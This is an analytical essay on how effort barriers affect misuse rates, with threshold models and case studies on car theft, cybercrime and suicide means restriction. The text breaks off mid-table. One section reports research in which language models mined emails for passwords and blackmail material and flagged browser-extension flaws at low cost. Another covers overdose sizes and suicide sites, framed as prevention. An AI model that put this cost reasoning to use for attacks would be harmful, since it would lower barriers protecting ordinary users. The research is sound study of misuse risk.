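# Effort and friction as barriers to harm, and what removing them does to misuse rates

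## What an effort barrier is and how its effect is counted

An effort barrier, or friction, is the time, skill, money or trouble that an act demands without making the act impossible. Many harmful acts may be rare partly because such barriers lead people who could carry them out to give up or never start. A steering lock on a car is an effort barrier, since a practiced thief can defeat it, but it makes car theft slower and harder to learn. An obstacle that makes an act impossible falls outside the definition. *Situational Crime Prevention*, by the criminologist Ronald Clarke (1997), describes a mine in the Californian Gold Rush that suffered repeated stagecoach robberies and began casting its silver into 400-pound cubes, which no gang could carry off on horseback. Whether barriers like the steering lock reduce the number of thefts is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer than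 it seems.

One component of effort can substitute for another. Money can replace skill, as it does for customers of a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a target offline) to people who could not mount one themselves. Exposure to other people, such as having to ask a shopkeeper, sign a form or find a buyer, is also a component of effort. *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016), a police manual by Clarke and John Eck, reprints an armed robber's account of choosing between crimes by weighing such effort. Burglary meant having to sell the goods afterwards. Dealing drugs meant too many customers, and "it takes too long". The robber preferred robbery because it was quick, so the choice depended on its effort relative to the alternatives. Exposure is hard to classify, because someone may dread a pharmacist's question as an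 embarrassment, which is trouble, or dread the pharmacist as a witness, which is closer to fear of arrest.

### Where the idea comes from

Suicide research and criminology arrived at similar ideas in the 1970s. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined British suicides between 1960 and 1971, when household gas was becoming less rich in carbon monoxide. Suicides by gas fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell. Researchers now use the term "means restriction" for any measure that makes a method of harm less available, slower to reach or less deadly.

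The Home Office Research Unit, the British government's criminological research department, spent years studying whether correctional treatment reformed offenders, with discouraging results. Its researchers noticed that a boy's chance of absconding from a hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how staff ran the place than on the boy's personality or background. If opportunity governed misbehaviour inside institutions, it might also govern ordinary crime outside them. Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, set out the resulting programme, which was to change the settings of crime rather than the offender's character. Clarke also recorded an objection that critics have raised ever since, that physical obstacles merely suppress an impulse, which then comes out on another occasion and perhaps in a worse form.

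"Increase the effort" is now one of five families of technique in the situational approach, along with raising the risks, reducing the rewards, reducing provocations and removing excuses. In 1988 Clarke and Pat Mayhew linked situational crime prevention to suicide prevention by treating the British gas suicides as a case of opportunity. If a change in the gas supply affected an act as deeply motivated as suicide, they could answer colleagues who thought opportunity determined only when and where people offend, not whether they do.

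### Four things a policy can change

| What the policy does | Example | Position of a determined person afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adds effort | Steering locks; smaller packs of paracetamol | Can still act, at more cost in time, skill, money or trouble |
| Removes the means | A ban on a pesticide | Must find another method |
| Makes the means less deadly | Less carbon monoxide in household gas | Can act as easily as before, with a better chance that the victim survives |
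| Raises the fear of being caught | Caller ID on telephones | Can act as easily as before, at more risk |

A policy directly tests whether effort deters people only if it adds effort and changes nothing else. Caller ID, by contrast, made dialling a number no more work than before, yet obscene and annoying calls in New Jersey fell by about 25 percent after the telephone company introduced it. The effects of bans are harder to interpret. Removing a method adds effort only through the alternatives, which may take more time or skill, but people may also reject those alternatives for other reasons.

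The British gas case is indirect evidence about effort because the gas became less deadly but never harder to reach. Gas made from oil, which spread in the 1960s, contained less carbon monoxide than coal gas, and the North Sea gas that followed contained none. "Means restriction" covers added effort, removal and reduced deadliness, so a finding that means restriction works does not by itself show that effort matters. The suicide, firearm and cybercrime cases below need to be sorted into these three categories before they can count as evidence about effort.

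Some policies increase both the effort and the risk of offending. Clarke and Eck warn that a physical barrier that slows offenders also gives other people more time to catch them. West Germany's motorcycle helmet law also had both effects. As police enforced it more strictly between 1980 and 1986, motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000, because impulsive thieves seldom had a helmet with them and riding without one now attracted attention. Clarke attributes the fall to the added risk, but bringing a helmet also takes effort, and we can't tell from the theft figures how much each contributed.

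### Attempts, successes and harm

The misuse rate is the number of harmful acts in a population over a given time. It helps to take it apart, because a barrier can work at more than one point. An attempt is a serious try at a harmful act, whether or not it succeeds. Then:

harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The first two terms multiplied together give the number of successful acts, and effort can affect both. Suppose that a country sees 1,000 attempts a year at some fraud, that 20 percent succeed, and that each success costs its victim £5,000. That makes 200 frauds and £1 million in losses a year. Now a bank adds a check that takes the fraudster an extra afternoon. Attempts fall to 700, and because more fraudsters lose patience or make a mistake halfway, the chance of success drops to 15 percent. That leaves 105 frauds and £525,000 in losses. Attempts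 have fallen by 30 percent and the chance of success by a quarter, which together cut the harm by nearly half, although each completed fraud still costs its victim £5,000.

The reduction in harm depends heavily on who drops out. Suppose instead that the check doesn't hinder those who go ahead, and that the 300 people who gave up were unskilled, each with a 5 percent chance of success. Together they would have committed 15 frauds. The remaining 700 people still commit 185, so harm falls by only 7.5 percent, although attempts again fall by 30 percent. Counting deterred attempts can therefore greatly overstate a barrier's effect on harm if the barrier mostly deters people who were unlikely to succeed.

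For suicide, the second term is the chance that an attempt ends in death. According to a 2021 review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, means restriction can make an attempt less likely, delay it, or shift it to a less lethal method. A less likely attempt lowers the first term, and a less lethal method lowers the second. A delayed attempt still counts, so delay saves lives only if the wish to die passes in the meantime. The case for delay therefore rests on evidence that many suicidal crises are short.

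### When people switch

A barrier in front of one method or target leaves others open. Substitution is a switch to another method when the first becomes harder. Displacement is a switch to another place, target or supplier using the same method. Either can leave total harm unchanged even as the figure officials track improves.

In Britain, requiring steering locks on new cars mostly displaced theft to older cars without them. New cars fell from 20.9 percent of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft barely changed. West Germany had required the locks on old and new cars alike in the early 1960s, and theft there fell and stayed down. Clarke suggests that the German rule also made it harder to learn to steal cars, because nearly every car was locked at once and beginners had no easy cars to practise on and few working thieves to learn from. Clarke allows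 that better German locks may explain some of the difference, but the comparison still suggests that a barrier's effect depends heavily on what it leaves uncovered.

Counting deaths by only one method can overstate the fall in harm, as the gas figures show. In England and Wales, suicides by domestic gas fell by 2,623 between 1958 and 1976, from 2,637 to 14. Suicides by all methods fell by only 1,482, from 5,298 to 3,816, because suicides by other methods rose by 1,141. Some of that rise may have had nothing to do with gas, since suicide was increasing in other European countries at the time.

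Substitution can also occur on a small scale. In Sri Lanka, where the government restricted pesticides, *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* records a rise in suicides by another method, but self-poisoning fell by much more and the overall rate dropped markedly. How much a switch matters depends on how deadly the old and new methods are and how strong the person's intent is. The 2011 review *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* disputes the assumption that blocking one method achieves nothing, because even complete switching can save lives if people move to methods that more of them survive.

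Clarke cites a 1994 review by René Hesseling of 55 studies that looked for displacement of crime. Twenty-two found none, and in the rest displacement never cancelled the whole reduction in crime. These results are encouraging but less conclusive than they sound, because, as the criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease pointed out, displaced crime may scatter so thinly over other places and offences that it can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. Benefits can also spread unnoticed. When a British bus operator put cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers, damage fell across the whole fleet, apparently because children could not tell which buses had them.

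### Reading a before-and-after figure

Most evidence on effort comes from changes that nobody randomised, such as a new law or a redesigned product. The usual tool is the interrupted time series, which compares the trend after a change with the trend projected from before it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) explain in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* that the design suits measures that began at a clearly defined date. In the basic version, which *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* applies to ambulance care, the analyst fits one line to the period before the change and another to the period after. A sudden drop between the lines suggests an immediate effect, and a change in slope suggests a gradual one. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say it is essential, though often omitted, for researchers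 to state in advance which pattern they expect. Otherwise, an analyst can try several patterns and report the one that gives the most favourable result.

Studies often report results as an incidence rate ratio (IRR), which is the rate after a change divided by the rate before. A ratio below 1 means the rate fell. Suppose thefts in a town have been falling by ten a year, from 200 to 160 over five years, and 120 thefts follow in the first year of a new barrier. The existing trend pointed to 150 thefts that year, so the ratio against that projection is 0.80, and the barrier accounts for a reduction of at most a fifth. Using the earlier average of 180 instead gives a ratio of 0.67, or a reduction of a third, because it counts the existing decline as part of the barrier's effect. Even the trend-based estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, which is the design's main weakness.

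A comparison area guards against that, provided crime has not been displaced into it. Clarke and Eck give an example in which crimes fall from 100 to 75 where police act, rise from 100 to 110 next door, and stay at 100 in a more distant district. Using the neighbouring area as the control gives a benefit of 35 crimes, while using the distant one gives 25. If the ten extra crimes next door were displaced, the true saving is 15, and using the neighbouring area as the control wrongly adds those ten crimes to the benefit instead of subtracting them.

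Uncertainty can also hide displacement. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) brought together 20 systematic reviews. One found that barriers at sites such as bridges cut suicides there by 86 percent, while suicides at nearby sites rose by 44 percent. The percentages have different baselines, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but the reviewers judged that the fall offset the rise. Another review reported no significant increase at other sites, but its estimated rate ratio was 1.46, almost the same rise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.84 to 2.54. That range includes both a modest fall and a rise of 150 percent. The studies were too small to tell whether suicides increased elsewhere, which is a reason to count them across the whole population as well as at the site.

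### What AI misuse evaluations count

AI misuse evaluations usually measure whether a model, or a novice working with one, can complete a harmful task or a harmless stand-in for it. The result bears on how likely an attempt is to succeed, but it leaves out how long the work took, what skill the person brought, and how many people would go to that much trouble. Two models would score the same if one got a novice to the end of a task in an afternoon and the other took three weeks. The blogger Zvi argues in *Levels of Friction* that this difference matters because AI makes easy many things that were possible but annoying, and some of that annoyance was holding fraud and other abuses in check. He argues from examples such as job applications and lawsuits, not from measured misuse rates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, accounts for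 effort more formally, estimating risk from the time a novice would need to cause harm and the novice's willingness to spend it.

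## Models of how effort changes the number of attempts

A simple model of an effort barrier gives each would-be actor a limit, T. This is the person's willingness to pay, meaning the most time or effort they will spend before giving up. If an act costs c hours, people whose T is above c attempt it and the rest don't. With N would-be actors:

attempts = N × P(T > c)

Here P(T > c) is the share of people whose limit T exceeds the required effort c, and N is the number of people who would act if doing so took no effort. Measuring effort in hours is a simplification, since money and skill don't convert into time at a fixed rate, but it is enough to show when a small change matters.

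The model also assumes that people know before they start how much effort an attempt will take. If they don't, some will begin and give up partway, which counts as a failed attempt rather than a deterred one. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed and let the time invested vary. They treat the probability of success as a function of that time, so added effort makes success less likely but doesn't stop anyone from trying.

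### Who sits near the present cost

Adding an eleventh hour to a ten-hour task stops only the people who would spend ten hours on it but not eleven. It makes no difference to someone who would quit after five minutes or someone who would spend a year. The effect of a small change therefore depends on how many people have limits close to the time the task already takes. Economists describe such effects as being "on the margin". *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (Ehrlich, 1996) summarises systematic analyses as generally finding that incentives affect crime on the margin. That finding doesn't establish how many people are near the margin for any particular act.

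Two invented populations show how much this matters. In one, willingness to pay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours, so that P(T > c) = e^(−c/10). Each added hour then removes about 9.5 percent of the remaining attempts, wherever it is added. In the other, it follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 hour and an exponent of 1, so that P(T > c) = 1/c for any cost of an hour or more. Everyone would spend one hour, half would spend two, and one in a hundred would spend 100. Going from 1 hour to 2 halves the attempts, while going from 20 to 21 removes about 5 percent. With 10,000 would-be actors in each population, the attempts are:

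| Cost of the act | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9,048 | 10,000 |
| 2 hours | 8,187 | 5,000 |
| 10 hours | 3,679 | 1,000 |
| 11 hours | 3,329 | 909 |
| 20 hours | 1,353 | 500 |
| 21 hours | 1,225 | 476 |
| 100 hours | fewer than 1 | 100 |

When a task takes 10 hours, adding an hour removes 9.5 percent of attempts in the exponential population and 9.1 percent in the Pareto one. A researcher who measured only that effect could not tell which population was being studied. But if a new tool cut the task from 10 hours to 1, attempts would increase by a factor of about 2.5 in the exponential population and 10 in the Pareto one. The effect of a small change at one level of effort is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a large change, or of the same change at another level.

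The blogger Scott Alexander made a well-known case in *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* that small frictions matter a great deal. China's internet censorship is easy to get around, but by his account the government is content to make forbidden sites slightly inconvenient to reach, because that discourages casual readers, and the people who persist already distrust the government. Companies offer a $200 rebate on an $800 television knowing that many buyers will never fill in the form. One blog accepted essays by e-mail but few people ever sent one, whereas many posted on its successor site once they could do so directly. Alexander acknowledges that embarrassment, as well as the effort of e-mailing, had kept people from contributing.

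All these examples involve large numbers of mildly interested people, who will put in almost no effort. In such a population the first small obstacle causes most of the drop in attempts, as the first added hour does in the Pareto case. Zvi makes the broader claim that people often do "vastly less" of something when a barrier goes up, even a highly solvable one. The model supports this only where many people are barely willing to make the effort now required. It gives no reason to expect the same for an act that already takes months, or one that only a few determined people contemplate. The rebate example also shows that what a person stands to gain is a poor measure of T, because people gave up $200 to avoid some paperwork.

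### Delay, bottlenecks and shared tools

The threshold model treats effort as a fixed amount of work that each person must complete. This doesn't describe delays well, because waiting a week takes no work, yet an intention can fade in that time. Suppose that half of all intentions to commit some act disappear each day. A three-day delay then leaves one attempt in eight. If half disappear each year instead, the same delay prevents only about 0.6 percent of attempts. Delays should therefore greatly reduce impulsive acts but hardly affect long-planned ones. Researchers have used interviews to find out how long intentions last. Attempt rates over time provide another test, because if people merely postpone their attempts, the rate should dip and then recover.

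A bottleneck is the step that limits the whole task. An hour saved on any step is equally useful when a person can move time freely between steps, but not when the task depends on something that extra time on the other steps can't replace. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives bank fraud as an example. Thieves can steal passwords in bulk, but banks reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money, often unwittingly, and send it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits the business, which would explain why stolen bank credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

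Suppose a gang steals 1,000 passwords a month and recruits 20 money mules, who can each make two transfers. It can complete 40 thefts. If a new tool doubles the number of stolen passwords, the gang can still complete only 40, but if the police remove half its mules, it can complete only 20. In this model, making one step easier has no effect on the number of thefts while another step limits it. The change may matter later, though. If mules became plentiful, the gang could use the passwords it had been unable to cash in, and thefts would jump partly because of the earlier, apparently harmless change.

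One person can also do part of the work once on behalf of many. Take an attack that needs 50 hours of programming and 1 hour of use. If each attacker must do both, only 61 of the 10,000 people in the exponential population would go through with it, or 196 in the Pareto population. Once somebody publishes the program, everyone else needs only 1 hour, and attempts rise to 9,048 and 10,000 respectively, even though nobody has become more skilled or determined. The model therefore predicts that misuse will jump when a tool becomes available, and fall among all its users at once if it disappears. A barrier high enough to deter 999 programmers in 1,000 offers little protection if the remaining one gives the program away. A toolmaker who charges for the tool removes less of the barrier, because the price offsets some of the time customers save.

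Herley argues that cybercrime is a lasting problem, rather than a series of isolated incidents, because attackers can spread one-time costs over many attacks in this way. Herley calls an attack "scalable" if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. The natural defence is to add effort or expense that attackers can't spread across targets. Herley cites randomising where a program's parts sit in a computer's memory, which makes a scalable attack non-scalable, and a proposal to charge a small fee for each e-mail. The fee would be negligible for someone writing to a friend but could ruin a spammer who writes to millions of people.

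### Why most weak targets escape

An attacker who only wants money should be willing to pay up to the chance of success multiplied by the target's value. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) puts this as a condition that attacking is profitable when the chance of success exceeds the cost divided by the target's value. A 5 percent chance at $10,000 justifies spending up to $500. If a defence halves the chance of success, the limit drops to $250, so even a defence that only makes attacks more likely to fail will make some attackers stop trying.

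Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, both at Microsoft Research, used this kind of reasoning to address a puzzle. Security experts often describe a system as only as strong as its weakest link. On that view most internet users should suffer constantly, since in one survey 90 percent reused passwords across accounts and about 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a year below 5 percent. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), point out that the weakest-link view can't apply to everyone, because two billion users cannot each have an attacker who studies them and finds their particular weakness. Attackers work on crowds, and what matters to them is the average return:

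expected gain = (chance that no bank or other provider stops the fraud) × (sum over all targets of chance of success × gain) − cost of the whole attack

Their best-known illustration is an attack on bank accounts that hold $100 each and have a dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1 percent of users choose such a password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of users, and that it can discover the bank username for 1 percent. If these are independent, the attack opens one account for every million people. It is also simple enough for others to copy, and if 100 attackers try it, they all reach the same account and get an average of $1 each for working through a million people. The percentages are assumed, not measured, but the argument holds even if they are considerably too low. If each were 3 percent, the average return would still be only $27.

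This arithmetic would not apply to an attacker who knew in advance whom to attack. But finding out takes effort too, and often the only way to learn whether somebody has a weak password is to try guessing it. Herley calculates that if 1 person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Good medical tests fall far short of that ratio. On the figures Herley quotes, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

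People with poor security benefit from other people's effort. If nearly everyone else chooses a strong password, guessing stops being profitable, and the one person who still uses "abcdefg" becomes safer without doing anything. Florêncio and Herley add that everyone can even be careless at once without making attacks profitable, so long as they are careless in different ways.

Florêncio and Herley's account also suggests that the number of attacks may change abruptly. Criminals repeat and copy profitable attacks and abandon unprofitable ones. If many of them face similar costs, they break even at roughly the same point, so a modest fall in cost can make an almost unknown attack common. A smooth curve like the exponential would miss this. Florêncio and Herley say that attackers' costs differ, which would make the change less abrupt. Their model also leaves out attackers who are motivated by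 revenge, curiosity or fame, or who want a particular victim.

### What happens when language models do the work

If weak targets escape because attacking them costs more than it brings in, cheaper labour could expose them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, supply that labour. They calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. That cost hardly depends on how many people use the software. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to break into than one with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times easier, so attackers concentrate on popular software. For the same reason, attackers treat all victims alike. They use ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, because it works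 on nearly everyone, even though a particular victim might pay far more to keep some secret.

An attacker has therefore had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. Herley described this choice in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. An attacker who spends effort on each person reaches far fewer people and must look for the rare ones whose high value is visible. An AI model that can read a stranger's files and adapt to what it finds might let an attacker do both.

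Carlini and colleagues tested parts of this and reported the costs. They used a standard public dataset of about half a million e-mails from the energy company Enron. Searching the whole dataset with a conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, but nearly a third of the results were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5 percent wrong, but cost $60 to $100. They estimated that the model was worth the extra money if a password would sell for more than 40 cents. Finding material for blackmail cost much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred from scattered remarks that an employee was having an affair, but running it over the whole dataset would have cost several thousand dollars.

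They also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, at a total cost of $270. The model flagged 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of which were of high severity. That is $90 for each serious flaw. The researchers thought such an attack was unlikely to be profitable at the time, since companies with millions of users were offering an average reward of only $501 for the same type of flaw. Still, $90 spread over 1,000 users is 9 cents each, which doesn't look like much of an obstacle. The larger obstacle was probably the work of checking the results, which the $270 didn't include. The researchers checked all 54 reports by hand, and the model could not produce working demonstrations of the attacks.

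Both costs have fallen since. Carlini and colleagues noted that a small model had already beaten the original GPT-4 at finding passwords for less than a hundredth of the price. Models are now also good at finding new flaws in popular software, which they were not when Carlini and colleagues wrote. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview reported thousands of previously unknown candidate flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and demonstrated that it could develop exploits autonomously. The paper emphasises that defenders can use the same systems to confirm flaws and draft repairs. It is doubtful how much this helps obscure software, because when Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the faulty extensions, only one replied and fixed the problem.

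Applying the threshold formula to targets instead of people gives a rough idea of the possible scale. A target is worth attacking if its expected value exceeds the cost of the attack, so if those values follow the Pareto pattern above, each halving of the cost doubles the number of worthwhile targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect a change of this sort. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, they argue that scarce human labour has long confined attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic attacks on everyone. AI agents, they argue, can probe thousands of systems at almost no additional cost, so attacks are profitable even at a low success rate.

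The argument's weak point is its assumption of "almost no additional cost". Herley had argued earlier that the attacker's cost is never really zero and is "the principal brake on attacker effort". If any attack were free, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would drown out all other traffic. Even when breaking in is easy, the thief still needs a way to turn access into money. Language models may help with that too, as the blackmail experiment suggests, but a gang short of money mules gains little from another thousand bank passwords.

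### Committed actors

A common objection to friction is that it stops only people who were never much of a threat. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study of attacks on the financial system, argues that raising the cost of an attack reduces the number of typical attackers but does not deter the few who hardly care about cost. Nagaraj and Lee think the systemic danger comes from those few, so they favour measures that make the worst outcomes impossible over measures that make them expensive. Their numbers are illustrative, so they show what follows if such attackers exist but do not estimate how many there are.

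The argument is sound within its limits, and the threshold model can reproduce it. Suppose 1,000 casual actors follow the exponential distribution, and another 10 people would spend 10,000 hours if they had to. Raising the required effort from 10 hours to 20 cuts casual attempts from 368 to 135, but all 10 committed actors still make an attempt, so total attempts fall by about 62 percent. If each committed actor does 100 times as much harm as a casual one, total harm falls by only 17 percent.

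A barrier can still reduce the number of harmful acts by people it doesn't deter. A committed fraudster with 1,000 hours a year can carry out 100 frauds if each takes 10 hours, but only 50 if each takes 20. This argument does not apply to an actor who wants to commit a single catastrophic act, the case that worries Nagaraj and Lee most.

If a well-funded state would attack whether the work took a month or a year, making the work easier will not make it much more willing to attack. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis for a similar reason, judging that states already had the resources they needed and would get little uplift from the models of 2025. Easier work could still make such a state more likely to succeed, or let it attack more often. A single committed actor can also remove the barrier for people who would never have built a tool themselves, by building one and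 releasing it.

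## Suicide rates before and after a method became harder to reach

In September 1998 the UK government limited the size of the packs in which shops could sell paracetamol, a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose. Pharmacies, which had been free to sell packs of any size, now had a limit, and other shops had to cut their largest pack by a third. The drug stayed on sale to everyone, and Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004), in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, acknowledged that a person intent on a large supply could still buy from several outlets. The law is therefore one of the purest examples of an effort barrier in suicide prevention, because it only added time and trouble for a determined buyer.

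Sales figures support this description. The average pack shrank by nearly a third, but annual paracetamol sales rose from 520 million tablets before the law to 580 million in 2001–02. The law's main aim was to reduce household stocks, because hospital patients had often told interviewers that they acted on impulse and used what was already in the house. After the law, someone in a crisis was likely to find less at home and would have to go out for more.

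Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or call or text 988 in the United States, at any hour.

### Deaths after the pack limit

*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) is the longest study of the law. It used an interrupted time series of deaths in England and Wales, covering 23 quarters before the law and 45 after it. The series included deaths from paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol, that coroners had recorded as suicide or as of undetermined intent. After the law, there were 17 fewer deaths per quarter than the earlier trend projected (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 25), a reduction of 43 percent, or 765 deaths over eleven and a quarter years.

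The estimate depends partly on the projection. Paracetamol deaths had been rising gradually before 1998, and the basic model assumes they would have kept rising for another 11 years. When Hawton and colleagues assumed no further rise, the estimated reduction was 35 percent. They also checked whether paracetamol deaths had just followed a general decline. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25 percent over the same period, but they didn't drop suddenly at the time of the law, and adjusting for them made little difference to the estimate.

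Manufacturers had begun to change their packs around January 1998, nine months before the law took effect. When the researchers ran a further check with the "after" period starting at that date, deaths were still lower than projected, but the sudden drop disappeared. This weakens the case for the law, because a drop at the right moment is a main reason for crediting it rather than some slower change. However, the new packs might well have reduced deaths gradually, since they came in over several months while people used up older ones at home.

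The law does not seem to have had a lasting effect on the number of people who took overdoses. In the earlier study, Hawton and colleagues found that hospital presentations for paracetamol overdose fell by 15 percent in the first year, but not in later years. Large overdoses, however, were 20 percent less common in the second and third years. In the 2013 study, too, non-fatal overdoses in England did not decline in the long run. The extra trouble the law created apparently reduced the chance that an attempt would end in death much more than it reduced the number of attempts.

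Interviews with patients also support this. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) reports on 60 people treated in hospital after larger paracetamol overdoses. Of the 58 who answered the question, 52 said they would still have taken the overdose if the packs had been smaller. Nine said they had known about the sales limit and had bought their supplies in separate transactions. These interviews can't show how many people the limit helped, because the sample would not have included anyone it had deterred or restricted to a small overdose.

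Ireland offers a rough test of a stricter limit. In 2001 it restricted packs to a size a quarter smaller than in the UK and allowed only one pack per purchase. Gunnell and colleagues compared 4,858 hospital cases in England with 3,509 in Ireland and found that the typical overdose was about the same size, and that Irish patients had used more packs. In both countries the amounts clustered around multiples of the local pack size, so packaging influenced what people took, but the stricter limit made no visible difference to the typical amount. The comparison does not show what Irish overdoses were like before 2001, and Irish shops may have followed the rules less closely.

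### Why a second analysis reached a different conclusion

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, studied the same law and also found a fall in deaths. The death rate rose from 8.1 per million people in 1993 to 8.8 in 1997, then fell to 5.3 in 2004. They estimated a sudden drop of 2.69 per million after the law, but concluded there was little evidence that the law had caused it, because deaths by some other methods had fallen similarly.

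They tested this by dividing the death rate for each comparison method by the rate for paracetamol, year by year. If the law specifically reduced paracetamol deaths, that ratio should jump when the law takes effect. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) replied in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that all four comparisons were flawed.

| Comparison | Did paracetamol deaths drop more when the law began? | Why the comparison is imperfect |
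|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | No | The same law restricted aspirin packs |
| Antidepressants | No clear difference | Doctors were switching to drugs less toxic in overdose |
| Medicines combining paracetamol with another drug | Yes, though deaths from these medicines later declined faster | Some of the people who died had probably taken ordinary paracetamol too |
| Suicides without drugs | Yes | Catalytic converters were making car exhaust less deadly |

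Aspirin is the weakest of these comparisons because the law restricted it too, so a fall in deaths from both drugs is some evidence for the law. Aspirin is a less pure test of effort, however, because the number of tablets sold roughly halved. The antidepressant comparison is harder to dismiss. A gradual change in prescribing could explain a steady decline, but it less obviously explains a drop around 1999.

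The two teams also counted different deaths. Morgan and colleagues included anyone whose death certificate mentioned paracetamol, even alongside other drugs. Limiting paracetamol packs could not have prevented deaths that were actually caused by another drug, so including them would dilute any effect. They also had only 12 annual figures, while the later study had 68 quarterly ones. With so few points, it is difficult to distinguish a sudden drop in 1999 from a decline that began after 1997. However, they calculated that their data could have revealed a fairly small divergence between deaths involving paracetamol and those involving aspirin or antidepressants.

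The law probably did prevent deaths, though perhaps fewer than 765. The fall in large overdoses supports this more strongly than the death trend does, because it is what one would expect if people had less paracetamol at hand. But Buckley and Gunnell cite two Scottish studies that found no change, and they suspect that poor compliance weakened the law. Three years after it began, a London study found that 46 percent of people who came to hospital with an overdose had bought potentially toxic amounts in a way that went against the law's spirit. Overdoses also remain common. According to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, Scottish hospitals admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning, deliberate or accidental.

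Australia has also recently reduced paracetamol pack sizes. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, which follows hospital patients in New South Wales, supports the policy as a way to limit harm from impulsive overdoses but argues that it is unlikely to prevent repeat overdoses.

### Barriers at bridges and railway platforms

Physical barriers have much larger effects at the places they protect than pack limits do. A 2020 systematic review for Cochrane pooled 12 studies of restricted access at bridges and similar sites. Suicides at those sites fell by about 91 percent (incidence rate ratio 0.09, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27), though the results varied greatly from site to site. Other reviews give somewhat smaller reductions. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes health guidelines for England, pooled 11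 studies and found a 76 percent fall, from 3.2 deaths a year per site to 0.7.

It isn't always clear that these barriers work by adding effort. A high, continuous barrier may make a place almost impossible to use, while a lower or partial one only slows people down. NICE's *Preventing suicide in community and custodial settings* (2018) describes a study of 121 underground stations in South Korea, where the operator installed doors along the platform edge between 2005 and 2009. There were 132 suicides at stations without the doors and three after installation. All three were at the two stations where the doors did not reach the ceiling; the other 119 had full-height doors. The study can't show whether the lower doors worked less well, because two stations are far too few to estimate their effect. The estimate was compatible with anything from a two-thirds fall in suicides to a large increase.

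Records from an English bridge fitted with a partial barrier show more clearly how delay can save lives. Deaths there fell from 8.2 a year in the five years before the barrier to 4.0 a year in the five years after it. Staff also recorded every incident in which someone died or seemed to be at risk, and there were about 39 of these a year before the barrier and 43 a year after. But staff were involved in 84 percent of the incidents after the barrier went up, compared with 71 percent before, and some said that it gave them more time to reach people.

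Those figures suggest that people still came to the bridge in similar numbers, and that the barrier gave others a chance to help. But the bridge's managers had also installed cameras and given staff a larger role in watching for people at risk. The cameras may have saved lives even without the barrier, and may also have led staff to record incidents they would once have missed. It is therefore hard to separate the barrier's effect from that of the increased monitoring.

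Road closures come closer to testing simple inconvenience. NICE found two cases in which the authorities temporarily closed the road to a clifftop site, once for maintenance and once during an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Suicides at the two sites fell from a combined 9.8 a year to none. In the maintenance case, drivers had to stop a little over a kilometre away, a modest obstacle for most people. But security guards began patrolling at night at about the same time, and the two closures together provided only 2.4 years of observation. The pooled ratio was 0.12 (interval 0.02 to 0.87), so even the size of the effect at the sites is very uncertain.

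### Whether people go elsewhere

Reviewers have disagreed about whether protecting one site moves suicides to others. NICE's uncertain ratio of 1.46, mentioned earlier, came from seven studies in which suicides at other sites rose from 3.7 to 6.3 a year. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) draws on a search for further studies and separates the results by where the deaths occurred. Its estimates for restricted access alone were as follows.

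| Deaths counted | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
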